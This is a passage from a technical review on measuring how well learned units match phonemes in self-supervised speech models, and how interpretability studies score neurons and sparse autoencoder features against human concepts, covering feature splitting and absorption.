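One version of the model predicts the phone directly, from a list of 3,293. The other first predicts 22 articulatory features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, whether air passes through the nose and whether the lips are rounded. In this section, "articulatory feature" means a property of a speech sound, not a direction in a network's activations. Each feature is present, absent or not applicable. /p/ and /b/ differ in only one feature, whether the vocal cords vibrate. The researchers tested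 both versions on the 55 training languages and on five new ones: Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian.

| Version | Languages | Feature accuracy | Phone accuracy | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features first | Training | 95.6% | 72.3% | 30.6% |
| Features first | New | 92.4% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| Phones directly | Training | 92.7% | 82.7% | 28.7% |
| Phones directly | New | 88.6% | 67.2% | 48.4% |

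Phone accuracy fell by 21 points in the first version and 16 in the second, while feature accuracy fell by only 3 and 4. This suggests that articulatory categories transfer better than whole phones. A model can already have learned voicing, lip rounding and tongue position from other languages, even if a new language combines them in an unfamiliar way. This also fits the finding by Abdullah and colleagues that phonemes with similar articulation tended to share units.

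However, the difference in percentage points exaggerates the contrast between features and phones. In the features-first version, both error rates rose by about three quarters, from 4.4% to 7.7% for features and from 27.7% to 48.8% for phones. A phone is a bundle of features, so small losses in each feature add up. If a phone had 15 relevant features, all of which had to be right, and mistakes were independent, the feature accuracies in the table would give a phone accuracy of 0.956¹⁵, or 51%, in the training languages and 0.924¹⁵, or about 30%, in the new ones. A loss of 3 points per feature would therefore lower phone accuracy by about 21 points.

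Predicting articulatory features first did not help with phones in a new language, though it should have if those features were the best level for transfer. The version that predicted phones directly was ahead by 10 points of phone accuracy in the training languages and by 16 in the new ones, although its lead in PER stayed at about two points.

The ABX results are better evidence that something abstract carried over. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues tested vowels and consonants both with the same neighbouring sounds in all three recordings and with any neighbours. On the five new languages, the direct version reduced HuBERT's within-speaker error from 3.8% to 3.0% with the same neighbours, and from 8.6% to 5.5% with any neighbours. The larger improvement was in recognising a sound in different contexts, which is part of grouping allophones.

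These results depended on supervision. Linguists chose the articulatory features, and MauBERT learned from labels which differences mattered in 55 languages. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply these categories to a new language once it has learned them, but it doesn't show that a network would find them without labels.

### Several inventories for one language

So far, each phoneme list has served as the correct answer. Chao (1934) argued in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* that a language can have several acceptable phonemic analyses, and that which one is best depends on the purpose of the analysis.

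One of his examples concerns the Mandarin consonants [tɕ], [tɕʰ] and [ɕ], which the standard romanisation writes as j, q and x. They occur only before sounds like the "ee" of "see" or the u of French "rue". Two other series, [ts tsʰ s] and [k kʰ x], never occur there, so no two words differ only in that one has, say, [tɕ] where the other has [ts] or [k]. A linguist could treat the first series as allophones of the second, as allophones of the third, or as three separate phonemes. In *‘Non-uniqueness’ Dies Hard*, Fu (1982) applied later ideas about choosing the simplest analysis to this case, found that they gave different results, and concluded that the problem was still unresolved.

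In *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis*, Duanmu disagrees with Chao and argues that a shared set of criteria can identify the best analysis. The test case is the Chengdu dialect of Chinese, which has the same three series. If a linguist treats the short "y" sound after [tɕ] as part of that consonant, "sharp" is [tɕan], "praise" is [tsan] and "dry" is [kan]. Leaving tone aside, these words differ only in their first consonant, so the three series must be separate phonemes. But a linguist who writes the "y" as its own sound can say that it distinguishes "sharp" from "praise", so the number of phonemes depends on where the linguist divides the word.

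Duanmu compares four ways of dividing Chengdu syllables, leaving out tones:

| Analysis | Phonemes | The word for "blow" | Phonemes in the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, glide and rhyme | 35 | tsʰ + u + ei | 3 |
| Whole vowel sequences | 42 | tsʰ + uei | 2 |
| Smallest possible pieces | 19 | t + s + h + u + e + i | 6 |
| Glide joined to consonant | 46 | tsʰʷ + e + i | 3 |

Duanmu prefers the last of these, partly because it makes rhymes easy to define. Mǎn ("full") and luǎn ("egg") rhyme in Mandarin because they share [an]. An analysis that treats [ua] as a single vowel gives them different vowels, so it has no simple way to say why they rhyme. This is a good argument against that analysis, but the preferred one has the most phonemes of the four. Someone who cared most about economy would choose the analysis with 19. Haspelmath (2024), in *The unsolved non-uniqueness problem and the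 dilemma of theoretical p-linguistics*, still considers the problem unsolved, and says that it is a problem only because linguists usually assume that there is one true analysis. (Sparse autoencoders raise a similar issue, because different training runs can produce different features.)

The choice of analysis would change a benchmark's results. DiscoPhon's one-to-one track would require 20 units under the smallest Chengdu inventory and 47 under the largest, each count including one for silence. PER would also change, because the true sequences would differ in length. If a system transcribed "blow" correctly apart from two extra phonemes, its PER would be 33% if the word were divided into the smallest pieces and 100% if each vowel sequence were treated as one phoneme.

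Current research projects also use different inventories for the same language. These are the counts for the five new languages in the MauBERT experiment, which DiscoPhon also includes:

| Language | MauBERT | DiscoPhon |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 40 | 29 |
| Tamil | 35 | 29 |
| Thai | 42 | 40 |
| Turkish | 47 | 27 |
| Ukrainian | 38 | 35 |

Both sets of labels come from VoxCommunis. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues count every phone in the alignments, but Poli and colleagues merge some symbols they consider variants of one category.

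The difference is large enough to reverse a judgement about a system. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues used MauBERT's most frequent combinations of articulatory features to propose an inventory for each language. In Turkish, this method found 25 of the 47 phones, a recall of 0.53 and the worst result of the five languages. Of the 22 missing phones, 19 were long consonants, which DiscoPhon doesn't list separately. All 25 phones it found are in DiscoPhon's list of 27, so its recall against that list would be 0.93. F1, which also penalises wrong proposals, would rise from 0.63 to about 0.85. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the true inventory to decide how frequent a combination had to be for inclusion.

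Peterson and Fillmore, in *The Theory of Phonemic Analysis*, call the difference between two analyses trivial if a rule can convert the symbols of one into those of the other. For a benchmark, even a trivial difference can matter. Take the 100-frame example, and suppose that a second linguist divides /a/ into two phonemes with 25 frames each. If every unit contains the two in equal numbers, the division adds 0.5 bits to the total uncertainty about the phoneme and 0.5 bits to the uncertainty that remains once the unit is known:

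PNMI = 1 − (0.294 + 0.5) / (1.485 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60

The original score was 0.80. Phone purity falls too, from 0.94 to 0.70, although the units are exactly the same.

DiscoPhon's results for Mandarin may be partly due to its list having separate entries for /a/ and /ɑ/. In the Chengdu dialect, the vowels before [n] and [ŋ] also sound different, but Duanmu follows a transcription that writes both as /a/ because the next consonant determines which one occurs. If most cases of Mandarin /a/ and /ɑ/ are predictable in the same way, a model that treats them as one vowel gets a worse score even though merging them is reasonable. Rescoring the same units with the two vowels merged would show how much the separate entries affect the score.

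### Labels that record the dictionary pronunciation

Even with a reasonable inventory, labels based on dictionary pronunciations can be wrong. Many English speakers drop the t in "last year". If the dictionary lists only the full pronunciation, the aligner still has to put a /t/ somewhere between the s and the y. Units that correctly show no t are then scored as having a deletion error.

Tone labels have the same weakness. In Mandarin, some tones change next to others. The two syllables of nǐ hǎo ("hello") both have a low tone in the dictionary, but speakers pronounce the first with a rising tone. Osakuade and King note that their Mandarin data don't mark such changes, so their probes had to predict the dictionary tone. A unit that recorded the rising pitch would be harder to match to the low-tone label.

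These errors could make languages look more different than they are. Speakers depart further from dictionary pronunciations in some languages than in others, and some dictionaries list more alternatives. Casual speech departs from the dictionary more than reading aloud does, which may account for part of HuBERT's doubled ABX error. DiscoPhon uses only read speech, so the effect should be smaller there, but measuring it would require a sample of hand-labelled recordings in each language. Poli and colleagues suggest finer phonetic labels because, with only dictionary phonemes to compare against, it is hard to know whether a model's units represent phonemes or the sounds that speakers actually made.

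### Learning a language's sounds without phonemes

A model can also learn what is distinctive about a language without forming phonemes. This is the main argument of *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, which draws on how infants hear the first consonants of "rock" and "lock". At 6 to 8 months, infants learning English or Japanese distinguish r from l about equally well. By 10 to 12 months, those learning English are better at it. Japanese has only one consonant similar to r and l, so an influential explanation is that infants have learned the phonetic categories of their language and hear every sound as one of them.

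The researchers tested a simpler explanation, in which infants only group short slices of sound. Their model took a description of the sound spectrum every 10 milliseconds and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a form of clustering in which each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud of points. It represented each slice by its probability of belonging to each cluster. The model had no labels and no information about where sounds begin or end.

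As with the infants, models trained on English distinguished American r and l much better than models trained on Japanese. The difference appeared after one hour of speech and grew with more. As a control, the researchers tested the first sounds of "wet" and "yet", which should be about equally easy for speakers of both languages to tell apart. The English-trained models did not have the same advantage on these sounds.

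They then checked whether the clusters could be phonetic categories:

- **Number:** the models formed 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language has phonemes.
- **Duration:** a cluster stayed the most probable one for about a quarter of the length of a phoneme.
- **Consistency:** the middle of the same sound, in ten repetitions of a word by one speaker, needed about two different representations. With ten speakers it needed about three.

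A recogniser trained with phoneme labels passed the same tests, so the recordings did not cause the clusters' failure. The clusters reproduced the difference between the two groups of infants, but the researchers concluded that they were too short and too sensitive to acoustic detail to be phonetic categories.

This shows that better discrimination of a language's own sounds is not, by itself, evidence of phonemes, though it doesn't prove that infants learn as the models do. The models learned from clear recordings of adults, and there are few infant experiments to compare them with. In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that there is little direct evidence of phonetic categories in infancy. They propose that infants first learn a space in which the important differences between sounds are large, without yet dividing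 it into categories.

A model of this kind would correctly score low in DiscoPhon's one-to-one track, since it has not discovered the inventory. But it may still have learned something specific to the language, which ABX on vectors could detect.

### Using words to find phonemes

Phonemes are more than a convention of linguists, because they distinguish words. A listener has to hear "thinks" and "sinks" as different words, and recognize two people's pronunciations of "sinks" as the same word. K-means lacks this information about words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) added it in *Self-supervised Semantic-driven Phoneme Discovery for Zero-resource Speech Recognition* to try to recover a phoneme inventory.

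They define two speech segments, x and x′, as belonging to the same phoneme if they are equally good evidence for every word:

P(word | x) = P(word | x′), for every word

The information quantizer is a network that cuts the recording of a word into segments of roughly phoneme length. It estimates the probability of every word in a vocabulary from each segment alone, then groups segments with similar word probabilities, even if they sound different. The only labels it needs are those identifying which recordings are of the same word. A linguist could collect these by asking people to name pictures, without knowing the language's phoneme inventory.

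Wang and colleagues prove that the method finds the exact inventory if it has enough data and certain assumptions hold. The segment boundaries must be correct, the number of phonemes, K, must be known, all phonemes must be equally common, and the network must be able to represent the true probabilities. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the number of segments, n, must be at least proportional to

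log(1/δ) / min(ε², log(K / (K − 1)))

Here ε depends on the two phonemes that are hardest to tell apart by the words they occur in. The more similar those words are, the smaller ε is and the more data the method needs.

Wang and colleagues tested the information quantizer on real speech, using separate English words from LibriSpeech, and compared it with k-means on a network that had also learned to recognise the words. They report a segment-level F1 score that combines phone purity and cluster purity. Increasing the number of units from 44 to 256 lowered the k-means score from 67.5 to 48.4, because the extra units divided the phonemes. The information quantizer's score rose from 65.9 to 69.7, so word identity seems to prevent many of these arbitrary divisions.

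The researchers also tested the system on Mboshi, a Bantu language of the Republic of the Congo. Its error rate, on a measure equivalent to PER, was 44.3%, compared with 63.1% for the best of the other networks, and fell to 25.8% when the system was given the true segment boundaries. These results overstate what word labels alone can do, because the system also used features from a recogniser trained on other languages. Only about 20 Mboshi words occurred more than 100 times, so the researchers used short recurring sequences as "words" instead. Finding such sequences seems to require a transcription, which an unwritten language doesn't have.

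The system often merged rare phonemes with more common ones. A more basic problem is that the definition doesn't group allophones that depend on their position in a word. The aspirated p of "pin" never occurs in "spin", so hearing it makes "pin" possible and rules out "spin", while the plain p does the reverse. Because the two sounds are evidence for different words, they belong to different phonemes under the definition. The definition does group variants that people use interchangeably in the same word, such as a t at the end of "cat" with or without a puff of air, so Wang and colleagues are only partly right that it allows for allophones. To group the two kinds of p, a system would also have to recognise that they never occur in the same position and that they sound alike.

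Word identity also can't settle every disagreement about the inventory. The theorem takes the segment boundaries as given, but Chao's alternative analyses place those boundaries differently. For example, [tsʰ] distinguishes the same words whether it is one phoneme or a sequence of three.

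## How is one feature in a vision or language model scored against one concept?

In speech, every frame has one unit and one phoneme, both from short, fixed lists. But nobody has a complete list of visual or verbal concepts, and one patch of a photograph can show a dog, fur and the colour brown at once. Hundreds of features may be active on the same token, each at a different strength. The labels come from human annotators or from another AI model, which may label the data wrongly.

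Researchers usually score one feature against one concept at a time. They choose a threshold above which the feature counts as active, then count the inputs in four groups: feature active and concept present, only the feature active, only the concept present, and neither. The feature may come from a sparse autoencoder or be a single neuron, whose output is one number in an activation vector.

### Comparing neurons with image regions

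In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested image-recognition networks, in which each neuron produces a map of its activation across the picture. They merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, in which annotators had labelled most of the concepts pixel by pixel. This let them test each neuron against 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes.

For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all image locations, and marked the regions above that level. They compared these with the labelled regions for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

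IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both, then together they cover 2,000 pixels and the intersection over union (IoU) is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. When several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest IoU.

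That threshold, an IoU of 0.04, is low. If the neuron's regions and the concept's each covered 1,000 pixels, they would need to share only 77 of them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold has no stated justification, and that only a small fraction of neurons passed it even in the best network. One reason to set it low is that a neuron active at 0.5% of locations can't cover a large concept. If sky fills 10% of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is about 0.05, while a neuron with randomly placed regions would score no more than about 0.005. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore evidence that the neuron and the concept are related, but their regions may still differ greatly. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

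Network Dissection also tested whether the match depends on looking at single neurons. It replaced the 256 neurons in one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures held exactly the same information, so a probe could have recovered just as much from them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. A concept can therefore be easy to recover from a layer even when no single feature in that layer matches it.

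Networks trained without human labels, for example to add colour to grey photographs or to solve jigsaw puzzles, had many neurons that matched textures but relatively few that matched objects. They may have learned fewer human concepts, or some that Broden lacks.

### Scoring a written description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used no fixed list of concepts. They showed GPT-4 excerpts of text with the activations of a neuron from an older model, GPT-2, and GPT-4 wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some excerpts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored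 at least 0.8.

Even those descriptions were often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of them and had another model write sentences containing words that fitted each one. The neurons were active on only 64% of these words. They also collected text on which the neurons were active, and only 50% of it fitted the description. The neuron for "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

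The high scores came partly from the choice of excerpts. Bills and colleagues scored each description on five excerpts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Only text containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

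Rating only the text on which a feature is active has the same limitation. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate such text from 0, if the description was irrelevant, to 3, if it fitted cleanly. A description that is too broad can get the top score, because the ratings leave out text where the concept occurs but the feature is inactive.

### The "pets" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 earlier methods, including those of Bau, Bills and Huang, all compare two lists of numbers. One, the activation vector, gives the feature's activation on each input. The other, the concept vector, gives each input's label, which is 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent, or a probability in between. The methods differ in the formula that compares the two vectors, the source of the labels, the choice of data, and whether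 an input is a pixel, a token or a whole image.

Their example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three only, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The right description is "pet", but someone might also propose "dog", "cat" or "animal":

| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
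| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too general, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three.

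Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the ground truth and the description as a prediction of it. Their recall is therefore the share of active inputs that show the concept, and their precision is the share of inputs showing the concept on which the neuron is active. Many other papers treat the concept as the ground truth and the neuron as its detector, which swaps the two terms. Huang and colleagues use the terms as Oikarinen and colleagues do, and their descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

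### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests of a score. Both start from a concept that describes the neuron correctly. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until the concept has twice as many labels, which makes it too general. A good score should fall in both cases.

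They tried 18 metrics on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The simulated neurons were active on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. These are the results for ten of the metrics:

| Metric | Score fell after deleting labels (real / simulated neurons) | Score fell after adding labels (real / simulated neurons) | Passes? |
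|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% / 100% | 0% / 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% / 0% | 100% / 100% | No |
| AUC | 95% / 100% | 59% / 60% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% / 60% | 70% / 70% | No |
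| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% / 100% | 60% / 44% | No |

Only the first five metrics passed. Of the other eight, six failed and two gave mixed results. F1 always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept's label varies.

Recall is calculated only from inputs on which the neuron is active, so adding labels to other inputs can't lower it. Deleting labels at random leaves precision the same on average. For real neurons, precision rises or falls slightly by chance, which explains why it fell for about half of the neurons.

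AUC fails for a different reason. When a concept is rare, false labels barely lower it. AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the ten inputs out of 10,000 that show the concept. The extra labels test adds ten false labels among the 9,990 inactive inputs. IoU drops from 1 to 10/20, or 0.5, but AUC drops only to 0.9995, because 9,980 of the inactive inputs still have no label. AUC passes the test easily on common concepts, but many sparse autoencoder features are active on far fewer than one input in 100.

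The last row of the table helps explain Huang and colleagues' finding. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs. But when half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, as in Bills and colleagues' method, correlation behaves more like recall and often fails to detect when a description is too broad.

Because random labels are an artificial way to make a concept broader or narrower, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged from general to specific. The same five metrics passed.

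They also scored neurons whose concepts they already knew, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, where training assigns each neuron a category. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. Precision got 0.80, nearly as good as F1, while recall got 0.67. So a metric that fails the label tests can still be informative, but relying on it alone is risky. The metrics might rank differently on hidden neurons, which have no assigned category.

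When the researchers added 1 to every activation, cosine similarity became almost useless for finding the right concept, while the other metrics were unaffected. The label tests don't detect this weakness. The researchers recommend correlation instead, which is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's average from its values.

Recall is popular despite failing the tests because annotators need to label only the inputs on which the feature is active. Some researchers reduce labeling by generating new images of a concept and treating all other images as negatives. But some of those other images will also show the concept, so some positive labels will be missing. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated examples and recall on real ones, then combining them into an F1 score, much as Huang and colleagues did.

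### The equivalent scores in speech

Scores that count a feature as simply on or off ignore how strongly it is active. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that this can hide differences between concepts. They compared Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with sparse autoencoders trained on it. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation. About 38% were shared by all four lists in the model itself, compared with about 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. But a shared feature might be weakly active on nouns and strongly active on verbs, so its strength would still separate them.

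Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the whole distribution of a feature's activations for each concept, and 1 again means no overlap. The average was 0.34 for the model's neurons, 0.54 for the 16,000-feature autoencoder and 0.60 for one with about 65,000 features. These figures may overstate the autoencoders' separability, because a feature automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, even if it is active only once in the data.

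Most of these measures have a counterpart among the speech scores:

| What it measures | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Name if the concept is the truth | Speech counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's active inputs that show the concept | Recall | Precision | Phone purity, for one unit |
| Share of the concept's inputs on which the feature is active | Precision | Recall | Cluster purity, for one phoneme |
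| Balance between these two shares | F1 or IoU | F1 or IoU | Harmonic mean of the two purities; V-measure is similar |
| How closely strength and label rise and fall together | Correlation | Correlation | None exactly, because units have no strength |
| How often an active input has a higher label than an inactive one | AUC | Inverse AUC | Loosely, 1 − ABX error |
| How far a feature's activations differ between concepts | Not included | Not included | Jensen–Shannon divergence between two phonemes' units |

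Feature scores don't match the speech scores exactly. Phone purity counts every frame equally, so common units have more influence, while papers on features usually average over features, which gives rare and common ones the same weight. Each frame also has only one unit, so if one unit covers 90% of a phoneme's frames, the others share the remaining 10%. Two features can each cover 90% of a concept's inputs because both can be active on the same input. No feature score is equivalent to phone error rate, because the concepts in an image or a text don't form a single correct sequence.

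### Choosing a label from an open list

Phone purity gives each unit its best match from about 40 phonemes. A researcher who labels a feature may choose from thousands of concepts, or from any phrase a language model can write. Having more options makes a match by chance more likely.

Suppose a meaningless feature is active on ten random inputs, and each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs. The chance that at least one concept appears in two or more of the ten is 16% with 40 concepts and 99% with 1,197. With 100,000 possible descriptions, it is almost certain that at least one fits three of the ten. The researcher could then report that the concept is present 30% of the time when the feature is active, compared with 1% in general, although the two are unrelated.

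Choosing the label on one set of data and scoring it on another guards against lucky matches, whose scores should fall back to about 1% on the second set. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so, using separate articles to write and test descriptions. Lucky matches are most likely for features that are rarely active. The neurons in Network Dissection were active over much larger areas, so luck probably explains fewer of their matches.

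A list of concepts can also be too short. Bau and colleagues warn, as does *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. In a comparison with human judgement, Bau and colleagues took neurons that people had been able to describe, and asked raters whether the human descriptions and the Broden labels fitted the images that activated each neuron most. In the first layer of the network, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the Broden labels. In the last convolutional layer, the figures were 91% and 71%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most of the first-layer neurons. A score based on Broden would therefore count many of those neurons as uninterpretable, even though people could describe them.

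Single-word labels also can't describe a neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, such as one that Bau and colleagues found. A written description can mention both animals, but OpenAI notes that a neuron might represent a concept people have no words for.

Some features may not represent anything that people would call a concept. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a model's weights to calculate which words each feature makes the model more likely to write. A feature passed their test if its top ten words were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few words. Only about a quarter of the features passed in two sizes of Gemma-2. This share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection, and a feature for something abstract, such as sarcasm, could fail because the concept has no typical words. Still,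 Liu and Deng make a reasonable case that some features affect the model's internal processing, for example by directing its attention to particular earlier words, and that no description of the input will capture this.

Even an accurate description may fit many features, the same many-to-one mapping seen with phonemes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven features.

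The researchers had labelled many features from the same area of grammar, so a random sample might overlap less. Some repetition is also legitimate, since the 101 features came from 18 layers and one concept may appear in several of them. But McCann is right that the usual scores can't detect the problem, because they test each feature separately. McCann proposes comparing two similar features, using text on which only one of them is active. If "plural nouns" describes both equally well, a judge who knows only the description can only guess which text belongs to which feature. McCann hasn't yet tried this with descriptions written by a model.

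### How far can automated explanations be trusted?

Researchers now apply these methods to sparse autoencoders, using two further tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, a language model reads a description of a feature and an excerpt, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, the model reads an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

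In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the way researchers build the examples can reveal the answer. Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 GPT-2 features from past fuzzing tests, whose results are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Examples with an active feature had 1.9 marks on average, and those without had 3.6, because the software used different rules for placing marks in the two groups. A program that only counted marks, and was told the number in the inactive examples, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. On a new set of 500 features, a similar rule that was not given this number scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The same rule gave no clear result on a small set of Gemma features.

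A token's position in the excerpt also helped predict activation. Neuronpedia's excerpts for these features were 17 tokens long, and 91% of the excerpts that activated them had the strongest activation on the ninth token. Always predicting activation on the ninth token gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the clues. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, one model's score changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. But if a program can get a high score without reading the description, the score alone is weak evidence that the description is good.

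With cleaner examples, there is better evidence that descriptions contain real information. Chen cut new excerpts so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and used a commercial model called Jev to predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation was 0.33 with the correct descriptions and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them among the features. The descriptions were clearly better than nothing, but predictions based on them still missed most of the variation in activity. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best result that a program can get without the description. (Autoencoders trained on random networks can also score well.)

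*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including difficult ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes a similar approach. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's, using up to 50 examples per feature where the feature is active, 50 random ones where it is inactive, and 50 where it is inactive but a similar feature is active. The third group should expose many descriptions that are too broad. Every example ends with the token in question, so the token's position doesn't reveal whether the feature is active.

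Such a test still has a much higher proportion of active examples than ordinary text. Suppose a judge given a description of the feature recognises 90% of active tokens and wrongly accepts 5% of inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.925. If the feature is active on one token in 1,000 in ordinary text, the judge will wrongly accept about 55 tokens there for every one it correctly recognises.

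## What if a concept is spread over several features?

A feature can score badly against a concept because other features cover the rest of it. In speech, researchers handle this with a many-to-one mapping, which counts several units as one phoneme. In sparse autoencoders, the problem can take two forms. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of the concept. In feature absorption, one feature seems to represent the whole concept but stays off in certain cases, where a more specific feature is active instead.

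### The first-letter experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied both problems with an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt that stated the first letters of two words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and had it supply the first letter of a third, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at the third word and used them to train a probe for each of the 26 letters. Then they searched for matching features in autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public set from Google DeepMind. For each letter, one or two features pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe.

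No autoencoder classified first letters as well as the probes did. When few features were active per token, the first-letter features were seldom active on tokens with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one (high precision and low recall, treating the concept as the ground truth). When many were active, the first-letter features missed fewer tokens with the right letter but were more often active on tokens with the wrong one (low precision and high recall).

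Splitting explains some of the low recall. In one autoencoder on the model's earliest layer, the letter L had two features, one for tokens starting with a lowercase l and one for tokens starting with a capital. To find such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly improved F1 for L but hardly changed it for N.

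The letter S provides an example of absorption. In an autoencoder on layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", is active instead.

Feature 1085 also carries information about the letter. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the S probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of that for feature 6510), but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. The researchers switched off features one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for S over the other letters fell. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from feature 1085, switching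 it off no longer had a significant effect.

### Why training produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small artificial example where they knew the true features. The four features were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. Then the researchers made the second feature occur only when the first did, just as the word "short" always comes with an initial S. The autoencoder's version of the first feature now switched off whenever the second was present, and its version of the second pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two features were unaffected.

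The training penalty explains the change. Suppose both true features are present at strength 1, and every direction in the autoencoder has length 1. Rebuilding the input with two separate features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along their sum can rebuild the same input exactly at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, and Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy, so more training would not remove it. Such hierarchies are common among human concepts. For example, every dog is an animal and every tennis racket is a racket.

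To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly while all of the letter's own features were off. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature was partly aligned with the probe and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other feature:

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter

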